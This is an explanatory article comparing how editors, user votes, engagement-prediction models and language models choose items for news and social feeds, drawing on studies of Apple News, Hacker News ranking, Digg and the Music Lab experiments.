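# AI-curated news and social feeds: how machine selection differs from human curation, and whether it can be unbiased

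## What is a feed, and who or what has chosen its contents?

A feed is an ordered list of news items or posts that a website or app shows to a reader and usually renews at each visit. Examples include the front page of a news site, the home screen of Facebook, and the morning digest that an AI assistant writes for its owner. Every feed is curated, meaning that someone or something has picked its items from a larger number and put them in order. For most of the history of news, editors did this. From the mid-2000s, readers' votes took over some of the picking, followed by statistical models that predict what each user will click on or reply to. Since about 2025, feeds have also been curated by language models, which are AI systems trained on text that can read the items themselves and follow written instructions about them.

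The choice matters because most people know public events only through what reaches them. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) lists complaints from critics, who have blamed Facebook's ranking for radicalising users, TikTok's for showing teenagers streams of eating-disorder videos and Twitter's for political bias. Editors were accused of bias long before these companies existed.

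Some selection is unavoidable. In 2023 Twitter, now called X, published part of its ranking code and said in an accompanying explanation that roughly 500 million posts were made each day. Reading one day's posts at five seconds each, without sleeping, would take about 79 years. Each time a user opened the "For You" feed, the app's list of recommended posts, the software pulled about 1,500 candidates from a pool of hundreds of millions and ranked only those. It did this some 5 billion times a day. Twitter delivered a little over 150 billion posts a day in all, so the average run could hardly have delivered many more than thirty.

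The numbers have since changed. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) reports about 1,700 candidate posts for the 2025 version of the code. X (2026) is less precise about its newer system, saying that it narrows millions of posts to hundreds or thousands before ranking them.

A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. This removes the ranking, but the user has still chosen the accounts, accounts that post often take up more of the feed, and the user doesn't see posts below the point where they stop scrolling.

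### The steps that every method shares

Thorburn and colleagues worked out how the big platforms operate from company blogs, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents, and found that they all follow much the same sequence of steps. The sequence also loosely describes how a newspaper works.

1. Gather a candidate pool, meaning the set of items from which the feed will come. A newspaper has its reporters' copy and the agency wires; a social platform has its users' posts. Large platforms use a cheap, rough method here, because running their best model over millions of items for every visit would cost too much.
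2. Filter the pool. Out go items that break the law or the house rules, and often items that are too old or that the user has already seen. X filters twice, before and after ranking.
3. Score or judge what is left. An editor weighs one story against another. A voting site counts votes, and a platform's model gives each item a number.
4. Put the items in order. Sorting by score alone can fill the top of the list with ten versions of the same story, so platforms adjust the result. Instagram, for example, has applied a penalty to successive posts from one author in its Explore view.
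5. Show the top of the list, often with advertisements in between, which a separate system picks.
6. Record what happens: clicks, replies, viewing time or, for a printed paper, sales.

The last step supplies data for the third, creating a feedback loop. Platforms train their scoring models on the user behaviour they have recorded, and that behaviour depends on what the feed showed.

Most public debate about "the algorithm" is about scoring. The earlier steps deserve as much suspicion, because even a fair ranking can't include a story that never entered the pool.

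### Four ways of choosing

An editor reads or skims the material and picks what readers ought to know or will want to read. She draws on knowledge that appears in no data set, such as what the paper ran yesterday, what a rival is about to print, and which official tends to lie. Her choices serve the aims of the news organisation, which include following professional norms and meeting its owner's need for revenue, and these can conflict. Every reader of the same edition gets the same front page.

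Other feeds use votes instead of that judgement. Users vote items up, or on some sites down, and the software sorts them by their totals, usually adjusting for age. This is popularity ranking, which can also use clicks or shares, as in the "most read" box on a newspaper's site. The method needs no information about what an item says. It reflects the tastes of people who vote, which may differ from those of people who only read, and it shows everyone on the same page the same order. Margarita Noriega, a managing editor at the newsletter company Morning Brew, recalled in Nieman Lab how publishers came to care more about what was "most read" than about what editors found "most relevant". She thinks the tension between the two is still unresolved.

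Engagement-based ranking gives each user a separate list. Engagement means recorded actions on a post, such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. A model trained on past records estimates how likely a user is to take each of these actions on a given post. The platform then combines the estimates into one score, using weights it chooses to suit its aims. For example, it can give viewing time a heavy weight if it wants long sessions, or favour replies if it wants conversation. Users also influence the ranking, but only through their behaviour, which indicates what economists call revealed preferences, meaning what people's actions suggest they want.

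In large language model (LLM) curation, a model reads the items and scores, ranks or picks them according to an instruction. A reader might ask for local politics and cricket but no celebrities. This is a stated preference, and it can differ a good deal from what the same reader clicks on. An AI agent also searches sources by itself, discards most of what it finds and writes a digest. *AI may be the new gatekeepers* quotes a presentation by the organisation New_ Public that calls such a briefing "an interface built for an audience of one", though a publisher could also give a model one instruction and show everybody the same result. Whoever writes the instruction sets the aim, but the company that trained the model has influenced how the model interprets it.

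| Chooser | What it works from | Whose aim comes first | Same list for everyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editors | The stories, plus experience and professional norms | The news organisation's | Yes, within an edition |
| Votes | Counts of votes, clicks or shares | The voters' | Yes, on any one page |
| Predicted engagement | Records of what this user and others did | The platform's, which sets the weights | No |
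| Language models and agents | The text of the items and a written instruction | The instruction writer's, within limits set by the model's maker | Depends on the instruction |

Real products mix these. Apple News combines human and algorithmic curation, according to an IBM article on news apps. Pew Research Center reported in 2026 that NewsGuard, which rates news sources for reliability, was launching a chatbot that draws only on sources the company has rated as reliable. People choose the chatbot's sources, and a model uses them to answer questions.

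X's For You feed is harder to classify because a model adapted from Grok, the language model of its sister company xAI, now ranks it (X, 2026). But this ranker uses a person's past likes, replies and shares to estimate the probability of further ones. It follows no written instruction about what makes a post worth reading, so it belongs with predicted engagement. Bekavac and Mayer found that Grok itself annotates posts and helps to moderate them elsewhere in the same system. Mark Zuckerberg has told investors that Meta is also "working on merging LLMs with the recommendation systems" behind Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

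### From front pages to prompts

Newspaper editors had chosen front-page stories for generations before Digg opened in 2004 and let its users vote stories up a shared page. Reddit followed in 2005. In September 2006 Facebook introduced News Feed, which gathered the activity of a user's friends in one place and over the following years came to rely on predictions of what each user would respond to. Twitter, founded the same year, kept its newest-first list for much longer. In February 2016 it added an optional feature that put the "best" posts from followed accounts at the top. Kokalitcheva (2016), in *Twitter’s New Algorithmic Filtering Is Here and Optional*, compared the feature to Facebook's "Top Stories". Refreshing the feed restored the old order, but the plan had still caused a week of anxiety among some of Twitter's keenest users. By 2026 readers could steer some feeds by typing a request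 in plain words.

None of these methods drove out the ones before it. Editors still run front pages, and Reddit still counts votes.

### How many people get their news this way

Pew Research Center's *News Platform Fact Sheet* (2026) gives the latest American figures, from a survey of 5,166 adults at the end of August 2026. At least sometimes, 59% of US adults get news from social media, up from 53% a year earlier, while 66% get it from news websites or apps and 70% from search engines. Among adults under 30, 75% get news from social media, compared with 37% of those aged 65 and over.

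Far fewer adults get news from AI chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, though the share is growing. About 15% do so at least sometimes, up from 9% in 2025, while 65% never do and only 1% prefer chatbots to other sources. Use is most common among people aged 30 to 49, at 20%, compared with 17% of the youngest adults.

These figures are self-reported, and the question about social media did not separate ranked feeds from chronological ones. The chatbot figure probably understates how many people see news that a language model has processed. In polling from the same month, 77% of adults said they come across AI summaries in search results at least sometimes (Eddy, 2026, *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*). Not all of those searches are about news, but most Americans get some of their news through search.

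Much of what researchers know about the inside of a ranked feed comes from X, because it has repeatedly released code that lets outsiders describe its system in more detail than any other platform's. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) lists releases in March 2023 and January 2026, and a set of ranking weights in August 2026. But only 10% of US adults regularly get news on X, down from 15% in 2020, according to Pew Research Center's *Social Media and News Fact Sheet* (2026). The share is 40% for Facebook, 34% for YouTube, 23% for Instagram and 20% for TikTok.

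### Choosing is not the same as rewriting

A feed of links can leave a story out or rank it low, but readers who open the story see what its author wrote. An AI summary involves rewriting as well as selection. The news app Particle, for example, gathers coverage of an event from several outlets and writes a single summary with links to the sources. This means selecting articles and then selecting facts from them, and the summary can get things wrong that every source had right.

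An auditor can check how a system chooses items by comparing the list with the pool it came from, but to check how it rewrites them, she has to compare sentences with their sources. Surveys tend not to separate the two kinds of failure. Haner (2026) found in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* that 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots say they encounter inaccurate information there at least sometimes. That could mean the chatbot picked a bad source, misreported a good one, or was right and the reader was mistaken.

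### What it means to call a feed biased

In a measurable sense, bias is a systematic departure of the selected items from a stated baseline. One-day accidents don't count, so a feed that shows too little foreign news on Tuesday and too much on Wednesday is erratic but may not be biased. When people discuss bias, they tend to leave out the baseline.

Suppose that 70 of every 100 political stories published each day concern the government and 30 concern the opposition, and that a feed of ten stories shows seven about the government and three about the opposition. The feed has no bias if the baseline is what publishers produced, but it favours the government by two stories in ten if the baseline is equal space for each side.

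Neither baseline is the natural one. A ranked feed could also be compared with what a panel of editors would have picked, what a chronological feed would have shown, or what the reader would have asked for on reflection. Earlier choices shape each of these baselines. For instance, a researcher who uses a chronological feed as the standard is using a list that already leans the same way as the accounts the user follows.

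## How do human editors choose, and what do they leave out?

Human editors leave out most of the news, and researchers have been measuring what they omit since 1949. Editors' choices are therefore an imperfect baseline for judging machines, even though editors were selecting news first.

*The "Gatekeeper"* (White, 1964), first published in 1950, describes how the wire editor of a morning newspaper in the American Midwest chose stories. The editor, whom the researcher David Manning White called "Mr. Gates", had about 25 years' experience and filled the front page and its continuation pages with stories from three news agencies. For a week he kept every dispatch he rejected, and after finishing work at one in the morning he spent up to two hours writing his reasons on the copy. White took the word "gatekeeper" from the psychologist Kurt Lewin and used it for a person who decides which items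 pass along a channel and which stop there.

Mr. Gates printed about a tenth of what he received. He rejected one story with the note "He's too Red" and dismissed 16 as propaganda. Asked about his prejudices, he listed President Truman's economics, daylight saving time, warm beer and "a publicity-seeking minority with headquarters in Rome". That same week, a Catholic cardinal complained about the agencies' coverage of another cardinal's trial. All three agencies sent the complaint, and Mr. Gates rejected it each time.

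White concluded that selection was "highly subjective", but his own count could support a milder conclusion. Of the 1,333 reasons recorded for rejecting stories, 423 were that the story itself was unworthy. The other 910 mostly concerned space, timing, distance or a better version from a rival agency. Notes about space became more common as the night went on, so a story good enough to run at eight o'clock could be rejected at eleven. Lack of space is not an entirely neutral reason, though, because other stories got the space.

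The mix he printed also resembled the mix he received. National politics made up 14.5% of the incoming copy and 15.8% of what he used, although human-interest stories fell from 35% of the incoming copy to 23% of what he used. Walter Gieber later studied 16 wire editors in Wisconsin and, according to White, found that they were "passive" and did not examine the incoming copy in a truly critical way. The news agencies had already done much of the choosing before the copy reached the editors.

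### What makes an event news

Journalists often say that they know news when they see it. The best-known attempt to be more exact came from two peace researchers in Oslo. Galtung and Ruge (1965), in *The Structure of Foreign News*, compared an editor to someone turning a radio dial, and asked which signals would catch that person's attention. They proposed that an event is more likely to become news if it:

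- unfolds in a time that suits the publication's schedule;
- is big enough to pass a threshold;
- has one clear meaning;
- is culturally close or relevant to the audience;
- fits what people expect or want to happen;
- is nevertheless surprising or rare, within those limits;
- continues a story already in the news;
- balances the other items on the page;
- involves powerful nations;
- involves powerful people;
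- can be told as the act of a particular person;
- is bad.

The first factor explains much of what newspapers miss. A murder happens between two editions of a daily paper, while a country's economic development takes decades. In their example, newspapers don't report on a dam being built until somebody inaugurates it. This factor also favours bad news, because harmful events, such as a house burning down, often happen much faster than good ones, such as building a house.

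Joye, Heinrich and Wöhlert (2016), in *50 years of Galtung and Ruge*, write that Galtung and Ruge reasoned their way to their list of news values without watching journalists at work, and that later tests have reached conflicting conclusions. Harcup and O'Neill (2016), in *What is news?*, looked for ten news values from their own 2001 study in 711 lead stories from ten British newspapers in November 2014. They also looked for them in 25 of that year's most shared news stories on Facebook and Twitter. A story could have several values.

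| News value | Newspaper lead stories | Most shared stories |
|---|---|---|
| Bad news | 62% | 56% |
| Surprise | 49% | 64% |
| Entertainment | 47% | 68% |
| Follow-up to earlier news | 31% | 36% |
| Powerful people or institutions | 30% | 12% |
| Relevance to the audience | 29% | 32% |
| Magnitude | 23% | 28% |
| Celebrity | 20% | 20% |
| Good news | 19% | 20% |
| The paper's own agenda | 7% | 8% |

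Only 25 of the stories were shared ones, too few to make small differences meaningful. There were two large differences: editors gave more room to the powerful, and people sharing stories preferred entertainment. Harcup and O'Neill then extended their list to fifteen by adding exclusivity, conflict, drama, strong pictures or sound, and "shareability", which is how likely people are to pass a story on.

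Such counts cover only the stories newspapers printed. Without the rejected stories, which White's study included, nobody can tell whether editors were more likely to choose bad news or there was simply more of it.

Pressures that have little to do with the event also affect what editors choose. Harcup and O'Neill list deadlines, rivals' exclusives, owners, advertisers and colleagues' opinions. A story that costs a lot to investigate is less likely to appear, while a well-written press release saves a short-staffed newsroom work. Lawyers can stop a story that might be libellous. Editors also follow each other. White wondered whether a wire editor could play down a story that the local radio station was playing "to the hilt". Most editors also feel some duty to inform. Mr. Gates thought his readers were entitled to news that pleased them and to news that told them what was happening in the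 world.

### Apple's editors and Apple's algorithm

Researchers have compared human and machine selection within Apple News, an app on Apple devices. Editors choose its Top Stories section, which appears at the top of the app. Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, said in 2018 that human selection would avoid "content that strictly has the goal of enraging people".

Apple News's UK editors took most of their top stories from a few outlets. CJR's *Apple News UK editors rely on six outlets* (2018) describes how the Tow Center, a journalism research centre, recorded the British app's Top Stories twice a day over three fortnights. Six outlets supplied 77% of the 1,031 articles: Sky News, BBC News, the Evening Standard, The Independent, The Telegraph and The Sun. The first three supplied more than half.

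Part of the cause was that Apple's editors could feature only articles in the company's own page format, which brought publishers little revenue. The Guardian and The Mirror had stopped using the format, so they never appeared in Top Stories. The Tow Center also looked at Apple's American newsletters and found that only 14 of 390 recommended articles came from regionally focused publishers, CJR reported.

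Bandy and Diakopoulos (2019), in *Auditing News Curation Systems*, made the missing comparison using the American app, which also had a Trending Stories section filled by an algorithm. They first checked whether this section varied between users. A simulated iPhone showed the same stories in all 50 state capitals, and 83 usable screenshots from real users showed no personalisation. They therefore used one simulated phone to represent all users, and collected both sections for 62 days in the spring of 2019.

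| | Top Stories (editors) | Trending Stories (algorithm) |
|---|---|---|
| Stories collected | 1,268 | 3,144 |
| New stories per day | about 20 | about 51 |
| Average time on display | 7.2 hours | 2.9 hours |
| Different sources | 87 | 83 |
| Share of the top three sources | 23.7% | 45.2% |
| Share of the top ten sources | 55.7% | 74.8% |
| Evenness of sources (1 = all equal) | 0.780 | 0.689 |

The evenness score is the Shannon equitability index. It multiplies each source's share of stories by the logarithm of that share, adds the results, reverses the sign and divides by the highest total possible for that number of sources. Editors' choices were less concentrated on this and every other measure. Editors also chose regional papers such as the Miami Herald when a story called for it, while the algorithm picked no regional outlets.

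The subjects differed too. Phrases typical of the editors' headlines included "affordable care act", "measles cases" and "brexit deal", while the algorithm's included "kate middleton", "found dead" and "florida man". Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, then a newly elected member of Congress, appeared in 12 Trending headlines but no Top Stories headlines. The editors may have judged correctly that she was mainly a celebrity, or they may have missed that many readers wanted to follow her.

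The same company's editors therefore look narrow in Britain and broad in America, but the two studies used different pools and measures. The second shows only that the editors drew on a wider range of sources than one algorithm did.

### An editor against an algorithm

Unlike the two Apple studies, *The Editor and the Algorithm* (Claussen, Peukert and Sen, 2021) recorded what people read. It reports an experiment on the homepage of a large German news site between December 2017 and May 2018. The site randomly assigned each visit to one of two versions of the page. In one, an editor ordered all of the roughly 80 articles. In the other, the editor's top three stayed in place, and software filled the fourth position with the article it predicted the visitor was most likely to click. The software based this prediction on the visitor's past clicks, if any, and on what other readers were clicking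 at the time.

Across all visits, the software drew 1.1% fewer clicks to that position than the editor. But when the researchers compared each reader's visits under the software with the same reader's visits under the editor, the software drew about 4% more clicks. The second comparison doesn't cover people who came only once, who made up about a fifth of the sample.

The two results differ mostly because of how much data the software had on the reader. The editor did better with people who had visited up to three times before. The software did better from around five visits and led by 18.5% at fifty, after which more data added little. The software also needed recent data. When a coding error stopped updates to its reader data for the first six days of January 2018, it drew 11% fewer clicks than the editor.

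The editor also did better when the news was surprising, since past behaviour is a poor guide to interest in something that has not happened before. On days with unexpected turns in Germany's coalition talks or sudden Olympic gold medals, clicks on the software's choices fell relative to clicks on the editor's.

Personalisation narrowed what people read. Claussen and colleagues measured this by squaring the share of a reader's clicks that went to each broad subject, such as politics or sport, and adding the squares. A reader who clicked on only one subject would get the maximum score. Scores rose by 6% under the software, and people who already read narrowly came to read even more narrowly.

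The software in this test controlled only one position, which drew about 3% of the site's clicks, and it could choose only from articles that the editor had already put on the homepage. The test therefore compared an editor working alone with an editor who had some help from software. It also scored both on clicks, which the software was designed to increase, though the editors watched click figures closely as well. In the journal version, *The Editor and the Algorithm*, Peukert, Sen and Claussen (2024) calculate that the best combination of the two could bring up to 13% more clicks.

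### Two companies that dismissed their editors

Facebook and Microsoft went further and took most of the editorial work away from people.

From 2014, Facebook showed American users a box of Trending Topics. Software detected subjects that were suddenly getting attention, and contract workers, many of them young journalists, decided which were real news, wrote short descriptions and chose the links. In May 2016 the technology site Gizmodo quoted a former curator who said colleagues had routinely kept out stories popular with conservatives. Former curators also said they had been told to insert subjects that were not trending. Other curators denied deliberately suppressing conservative news, and Gizmodo found no evidence that management had ordered it.

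Republican senator John Thune demanded an explanation. Facebook replied that its curators had approved liberal and conservative topics at virtually identical rates, and that it had found no systematic bias, though it could not rule out isolated improper acts or unintentional bias. The evidence on both sides was weak, because the accusations rested on anonymous recollections and Facebook's defense rested on its own unpublished analysis. Equal approval rates would not settle the matter, because they don't show whether the rejected topics deserved to be rejected.

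In August 2016 Facebook dismissed its Trending curators and stopped writing descriptions. It kept a smaller role for people, who checked that each topic referred to a real event. Within days Trending was promoting a false story that Fox News had fired its presenter Megyn Kelly for supporting Hillary Clinton. The remaining reviewers had accepted it because there were enough articles and posts about it. The Washington Post then monitored Trending for about three weeks and found five fabricated stories and three seriously inaccurate ones. Its count does not show how many hoaxes the old team had let through. But the Kelly case shows how the new arrangement could fail, because a popular false story produces the same burst of attention as a real event, and a reviewer has to know enough to doubt it. Facebook closed Trending in 2018.

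Microsoft had less political reasons for replacing editors with AI. Contract journalists on its MSN news site chose articles from partner publishers and adjusted headlines and pictures. In May 2020, news outlets reported that Microsoft would let about 50 of them go in the United States and 27 in Britain, and give more of the work to AI. Before the British team had left, The Guardian reported that the software had illustrated an article about the singer Jade Thirlwall's experience of racism with a photograph of her bandmate Leigh-Anne Pinnock. Thirlwall, who like Pinnock is of mixed heritage, complained publicly.

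Worse errors followed in 2023. MSN carried another site's garbled obituary, which called a dead basketball player "useless" in its headline, and Microsoft's news service placed an AI-generated poll beside a Guardian article, inviting readers to guess how a young woman had died. These failures were serious, but without an error rate for the journalists who came before, we can't tell from anecdotes how much worse the selection became overall.

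### What editors add, and what they cost readers

The evidence for keeping editors is strongest for new or doubtful events, when past clicks and bursts of attention are misleading guides. Editors can also give a large public the same few stories to argue about. Editors at Apple's news app did this for a reported 85 million monthly users in 2019, but the app's algorithmic section also gave users the same stories. A shared agenda therefore depends more on giving everyone the same list than on whether editors or an algorithm choose the stories.

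A small team of editors can read only so much, and they have to be paid. Apple's editors considered 100 to 200 pitches a day in 2018, a tiny number by a platform's standards. Some large publishers could pitch to them directly through private chat channels, which gave them an advantage over smaller ones. Editors who share a background may also share blind spots, which readers can't easily identify.

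Accountability is a better argument for editors in principle than in practice. Mr. Gates could explain his choices, but Apple disclosed so little that even an editor at BBC News, one of its launch partners, told Slate that Apple's choices were sometimes hard to understand, as CJR noted.

That secrecy has since become a political problem. Apple News still combines editors with algorithms, and in early 2026 the Media Research Center, a conservative watchdog, reported that none of the app's 620 top stories in January came from a conservative outlet. It counted 440 from left-of-centre outlets, according to a source cited by Senator Blackburn's office in a letter to Apple. The head of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), America's consumer protection agency, wrote to Tim Cook to complain, but insisted that the agency was not the "speech police", as Fortune's *Trump's FTC chief says he's not the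 'speech police'* (2026) reported. In December the watchdog urged the FTC's head to open a formal investigation, a request Cornelio announced on the group's own site in *MRC President David Bozell Urges FTC Chairman to Investigate Apple News* (2026). AppleInsider's *Right-wing think tank again wrongly wants Apple News punished for bias* (2026) argued that the group misunderstands the service and that its research methods create the pattern it complains about.

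The watchdog's labels are open to dispute, since it classes the Associated Press as "leftist". But if it is right that Apple's editors picked zero stories from conservative outlets, chance is an unlikely explanation. If just 1% of the eligible stories had come from those outlets, 620 random picks would have missed them all only about once in 500 tries. The cause could be the editors' politics, their view of which outlets are reliable, or a pool that contained few suitable articles from conservative outlets. Apple could narrow this down by publishing what its editors rejected and why, as one wire editor did in 1949.

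## What happens when votes set the order?

Apple doesn't disclose its editors' reasons for choosing stories, but a site that ranks stories by votes shows the reason for each story's position, which is the number of people who voted for it. The weakness of ranking by votes is that people can vote only on the stories they see, and what they see depends largely on earlier votes.

### How a story rises and sinks

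On Hacker News, a link-sharing site popular with programmers, anyone with an account can submit a link. It first appears on a page of new submissions, which relatively few readers visit. If enough of them vote for it quickly, it moves to the front page, where many more people can vote for it. It then drops as it ages, and newer stories take its place.

Shirriff (2013), in *How Hacker News ranking really works*, gives the formula, in which ^ means "to the power of":

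score = (votes − 1)^0.8 ÷ (age in hours + 2)^1.8 × penalties

Subtracting one removes the vote that each story starts with. The power of 0.8 makes every further vote worth slightly less than the one before. The larger power on age means that even a story gaining votes at a steady rate will eventually sink. Here is the formula applied to two invented stories without penalties:

| | Older story | Newer story |
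|---|---|---|
| Votes | 201 | 21 |
| Age | 10 hours | 1 hour |
| (votes − 1)^0.8 | 69.3 | 11.0 |
| (age + 2)^1.8 | 87.6 | 7.2 |
| Score | 0.79 | 1.52 |

The newer story ranks higher even though it has about a tenth as many votes. The older one would need more than 450 votes to match its rank. The newer story also ranks higher under a simpler version of the formula that leaves out the 0.8.

Lowering a story's score as it ages keeps the page fresh, but it favours stories that people can judge quickly. An hour after submission, a story needs about two and a half times as many votes as a brand-new one to get the same score. A long investigation that takes an hour to read is therefore at a disadvantage, unless people vote for it before finishing it.

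The order also depends on penalties, not just votes and age. Shirriff tracked the top 60 stories for several days in November 2013, compared their positions with the formula, and found penalties on about 20% of front-page stories. Any story with "NSA" (the American surveillance agency) in its title had its score multiplied by 0.4, which had the same effect as cutting its votes to about a third. Hacker News later dropped this rule. Many well-known sites, including The Guardian and YouTube, also had automatic penalties. Stories with at least 40 comments, and more comments than votes, fell abruptly. One dropped from 5th to 22nd place as soon as it reached 40 comments.

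Some of these rules have sensible purposes, such as discouraging angry arguments. But a reader couldn't have known about them from the vote counts alone. Even Shirriff couldn't tell whether some penalties came from administrators or from users flagging stories.

### Early votes bring later ones

Sociologists call it cumulative advantage when whatever is ahead gains more because it is ahead. The Hacker News formula makes the first few votes especially valuable. Five extra votes raise the score of a story with five votes by 91%, but raise the score of a story with 201 by only 2%. If a story's first readers happen to be in a generous mood, it may reach the front page while an equally good story disappears.

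It's hard to measure how much of this is luck, because each story has only one history. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) solved that problem by creating several histories at once, using songs instead of news. The researchers recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for American teenagers and young adults, and offered them 48 songs by little-known bands. Participants could listen to a song, rate it and download it free.

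The researchers ran two experiments on this website, called Music Lab, between October 2004 and March 2005. In each, they randomly assigned a fifth of the participants to a group that saw only the names of the bands and songs. They divided the others among eight "worlds" of about 700 people each, where participants also saw how many times earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in each world. The songs appeared in random order in one experiment, while in the other the most downloaded song came first, much as on a voting site.

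In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in each of the eight worlds than in the group that saw no counts. A song's success also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the group without counts. Both effects were stronger when the songs appeared in order of popularity.

Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its share of downloads among people who couldn't see download counts. By this standard, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could finish almost anywhere. Popularity therefore gave some information about quality, but not enough to justify a precise ranking.

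Comparisons between the two experiments are less reliable than comparisons within each one, because the experiments differed in layout as well as order. Their participants also differed, with 36% female in one experiment and 74% in the other. Songs also differ from news. A good song can become popular after months, while a story that gets little attention in its first few hours on Hacker News has little chance of getting it later.

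False popularity can also become real. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, the experimenters displayed false figures that inverted the songs' true popularity. Most songs then gained or lost popularity in line with those figures, although the inverted order did not last across the market as a whole.

Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues reanalysed the Music Lab data in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (2012) and found that other people's choices affected which songs participants sampled, but not whether they downloaded a song after sampling it. A song's position on the page also mattered. This suggests that people made up their own minds about the songs they opened, and that the ranking did harm by keeping them from opening the rest.

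Votes on written opinions seem to be less independent. In *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) report a five-month experiment on 101,281 comments on an unnamed social news site. They randomly gave some comments an upvote or a downvote as soon as they appeared, and left others alone for comparison.

MIT News reported that the next person to see a comment with a fake upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it than if it had been left alone, and that these comments ended with ratings 25% higher on average. Fake downvotes had no such lasting effect. Taylor (2013) explains in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that some users added their own downvotes while others corrected the fake ones, and the two reactions cancelled out.

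Taylor and his colleagues also checked whether the fake votes had merely attracted different kinds of voters. They found little sign of this and concluded that at least part of the effect was a change of opinion. That conclusion is in tension with the reanalysis of Music Lab, but people may be readier to follow others when voting on a comment, which takes a second and commits them to nothing, than when downloading a song, which means choosing something to keep.

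The effect appeared for comments on politics, business, and culture and society, but not on economics, IT, general news or "fun". Duncan Watts, one of the Music Lab researchers, asked whether the asymmetry between positive and negative votes came from a generally friendly tone on this site.

### Few people vote, and some of them cheat

Votes come from only part of the audience. In both Music Lab experiments, the median participant listened to one song and downloaded none, so at least half added nothing to the download counts that guided everyone else.

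On a news site, the people who review new submissions have the most influence, because they decide which stories the larger public gets to vote on. Digg, an early voting site, published a ranking of its top users until February 2007. When Digg decided to drop the ranking, the programmer Simon Willison remarked on how strongly such a simple feature could affect behaviour on a site (Willison (2007), in *2nd February 2007*).

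A small electorate is also easy to manipulate. Suppose ten friends vote for a story on Hacker News as soon as one of them submits it. Its score would be about 1.7, higher than either story in the table above, unless the site detected and discounted the votes. The first-vote experiment suggests that these ten votes would then attract genuine ones. Sinan Aral, one of the researchers, warned that political operatives and marketers could exploit this effect.

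In the same experiment, other users made up for hostile votes, which is somewhat reassuring. But it tested only a single downvote on a comment that people could still see. An organised group can cast dozens, which on some sites is enough to hide a story before other users can correct the result.

### Digg's many lives

Kevin Rose's site Digg, launched in 2004, had most of these problems. Users could "digg" a story to push it up or "bury" it to push it down. At its peak, Digg had 40 million monthly users, according to Fortune (2025), and major publishers such as The New York Times put "Digg This" buttons on their pages. According to Gizmodo's *Remember Digg?*, a popular story could send a website so many visitors that its servers crashed, which people called the "Digg effect". That traffic gave people good reason to game the votes.

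Burying caused the most bitter disputes. Enough buries could keep a story off the front page, and Digg did not show who had cast them. In August 2010 the left-leaning site AlterNet accused a group of conservative users, the Digg Patriots, of using a mailing list to coordinate buries of stories they disliked. A story buried this way looked to other readers much like one that had interested no one.

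Later that month Digg released a redesign, version 4, which removed the bury button. In *You Digg?*, a former user, idiallo, remembers it as "a slap in the face" to a community that had no say. One blogger, Farquhar (2026), estimates in *Digg v4 and lessons not learned* that the redesign wiped out 90% of the site's value and users within six weeks. Digg never recovered its position, and its owners sold it in parts in 2012. Farquhar recalls that by then it had become little more than a front page for its rival Reddit.

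Rose bought Digg back in 2025 with Alexis Ohanian, a co-founder of Reddit, and opened a new version to the public in January 2026. Users again posted links and voted them up or down, this time within separate communities. The company knew fake accounts would be a problem and planned to combine several signs that a user was genuine. In some communities, it might ask people to prove that they owned the product being discussed.

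These defences failed almost at once. Spammers noticed within hours that Google still gave weight to links from Digg, so a post there could raise a website's position in search results. AI agents and other automated accounts arrived in large numbers. Digg banned tens of thousands of accounts and used outside detection services, but closed the site in March. Its chief executive, Justin Mezzell, wrote that if a site can't trust its votes, "you've lost the foundation a community platform is built on". 9to5Mac's *Digg shuts down two months after highly anticipated return* quotes his statement at length.

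Bots were one cause, but Mezzell also said the company had failed to find a place in the market against established platforms, NDTV reported. The two problems probably made each other worse, because it takes fewer fake voters to change the result when a site has few real ones.

### Choosing the voters

Digg relaunched in May 2026 without public voting. Its new site collects AI news by following the X posts of 1,000 people in AI research, investment and media. Digg chose them using X's social graph, the record of which accounts are connected to which. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, topped the list when the site opened, according to Engadget's *Digg is back again, this time to aggregate AI news*. Software groups the posts by story and curates the page based on how much attention each story gets and the sentiment of the posts. Next to each story, readers see the profile pictures of people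 who posted about it.

This solves the problem that closed the previous version. A spammer with 10,000 fake accounts has no votes unless one of those accounts gets onto the list. It also makes the voters visible, which Digg's buriers never were.

But most of the popularity bias now comes from how the 1,000 are chosen. People tend to become well connected on X partly because they were already well known, which is the same cumulative advantage that popular stories have. The 1,000 also read X, so its ranking can affect what they post about and therefore what Digg shows. Many of them also have a stake in the news. If a single AI company employed 30 of the 1,000, a product launch that all 30 posted about could look like an important story.

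A post is also a poorer signal than a vote. Someone who pushes a "digg" button wants others to see the story, whereas someone who posts about it may be promoting it, mocking it or correcting it. Sentiment analysis can separate praise from criticism, but it can't determine which should raise a story's rank. For example, if 200 experts post to debunk a false claim, the claim might deserve a high place in the feed or no place at all.

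The new Digg therefore resembles a large panel of editors more than a public vote, although its members aren't trying to act as editors. Rose has promised to cover other subjects, but the choice of people would be harder to defend in politics, where people disagree about who the experts are.

### The case for votes

Public voting still has advantages over competing methods. Anyone can submit a story without knowing an editor, and anyone can check a published formula with a calculator. Since every reader sees the same list, outsiders can also catch the site breaking its own rules. Shirriff was able to expose the hidden penalties on Hacker News because the stories' vote counts, ages and order were all public. He could not have done this with a feed that ordered stories differently for each user based on private predictions.

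A single list can shut out a minority's interests, though. On a site with plenty of stories about both football and music, 60% of voters might care only about football and 40% only about music. If everyone votes for every story on their own subject, football fills the entire front page. Although each vote counts equally, the majority gets all of the top ten places, when a proportional share would be six.

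Reddit reduces this problem by dividing its users into communities, each with its own votes and list, and Digg did the same in January 2026. Music lovers, for example, get their own page. But each page has fewer voters, so a handful of friends or bots can take it over more easily.

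## How does a feed that predicts engagement choose?

A feed that predicts engagement no longer fills the page with what football fans want at the expense of music lovers. But it has no single public list to check, so outsiders have to study what it shows to many different people or read the platform's code.

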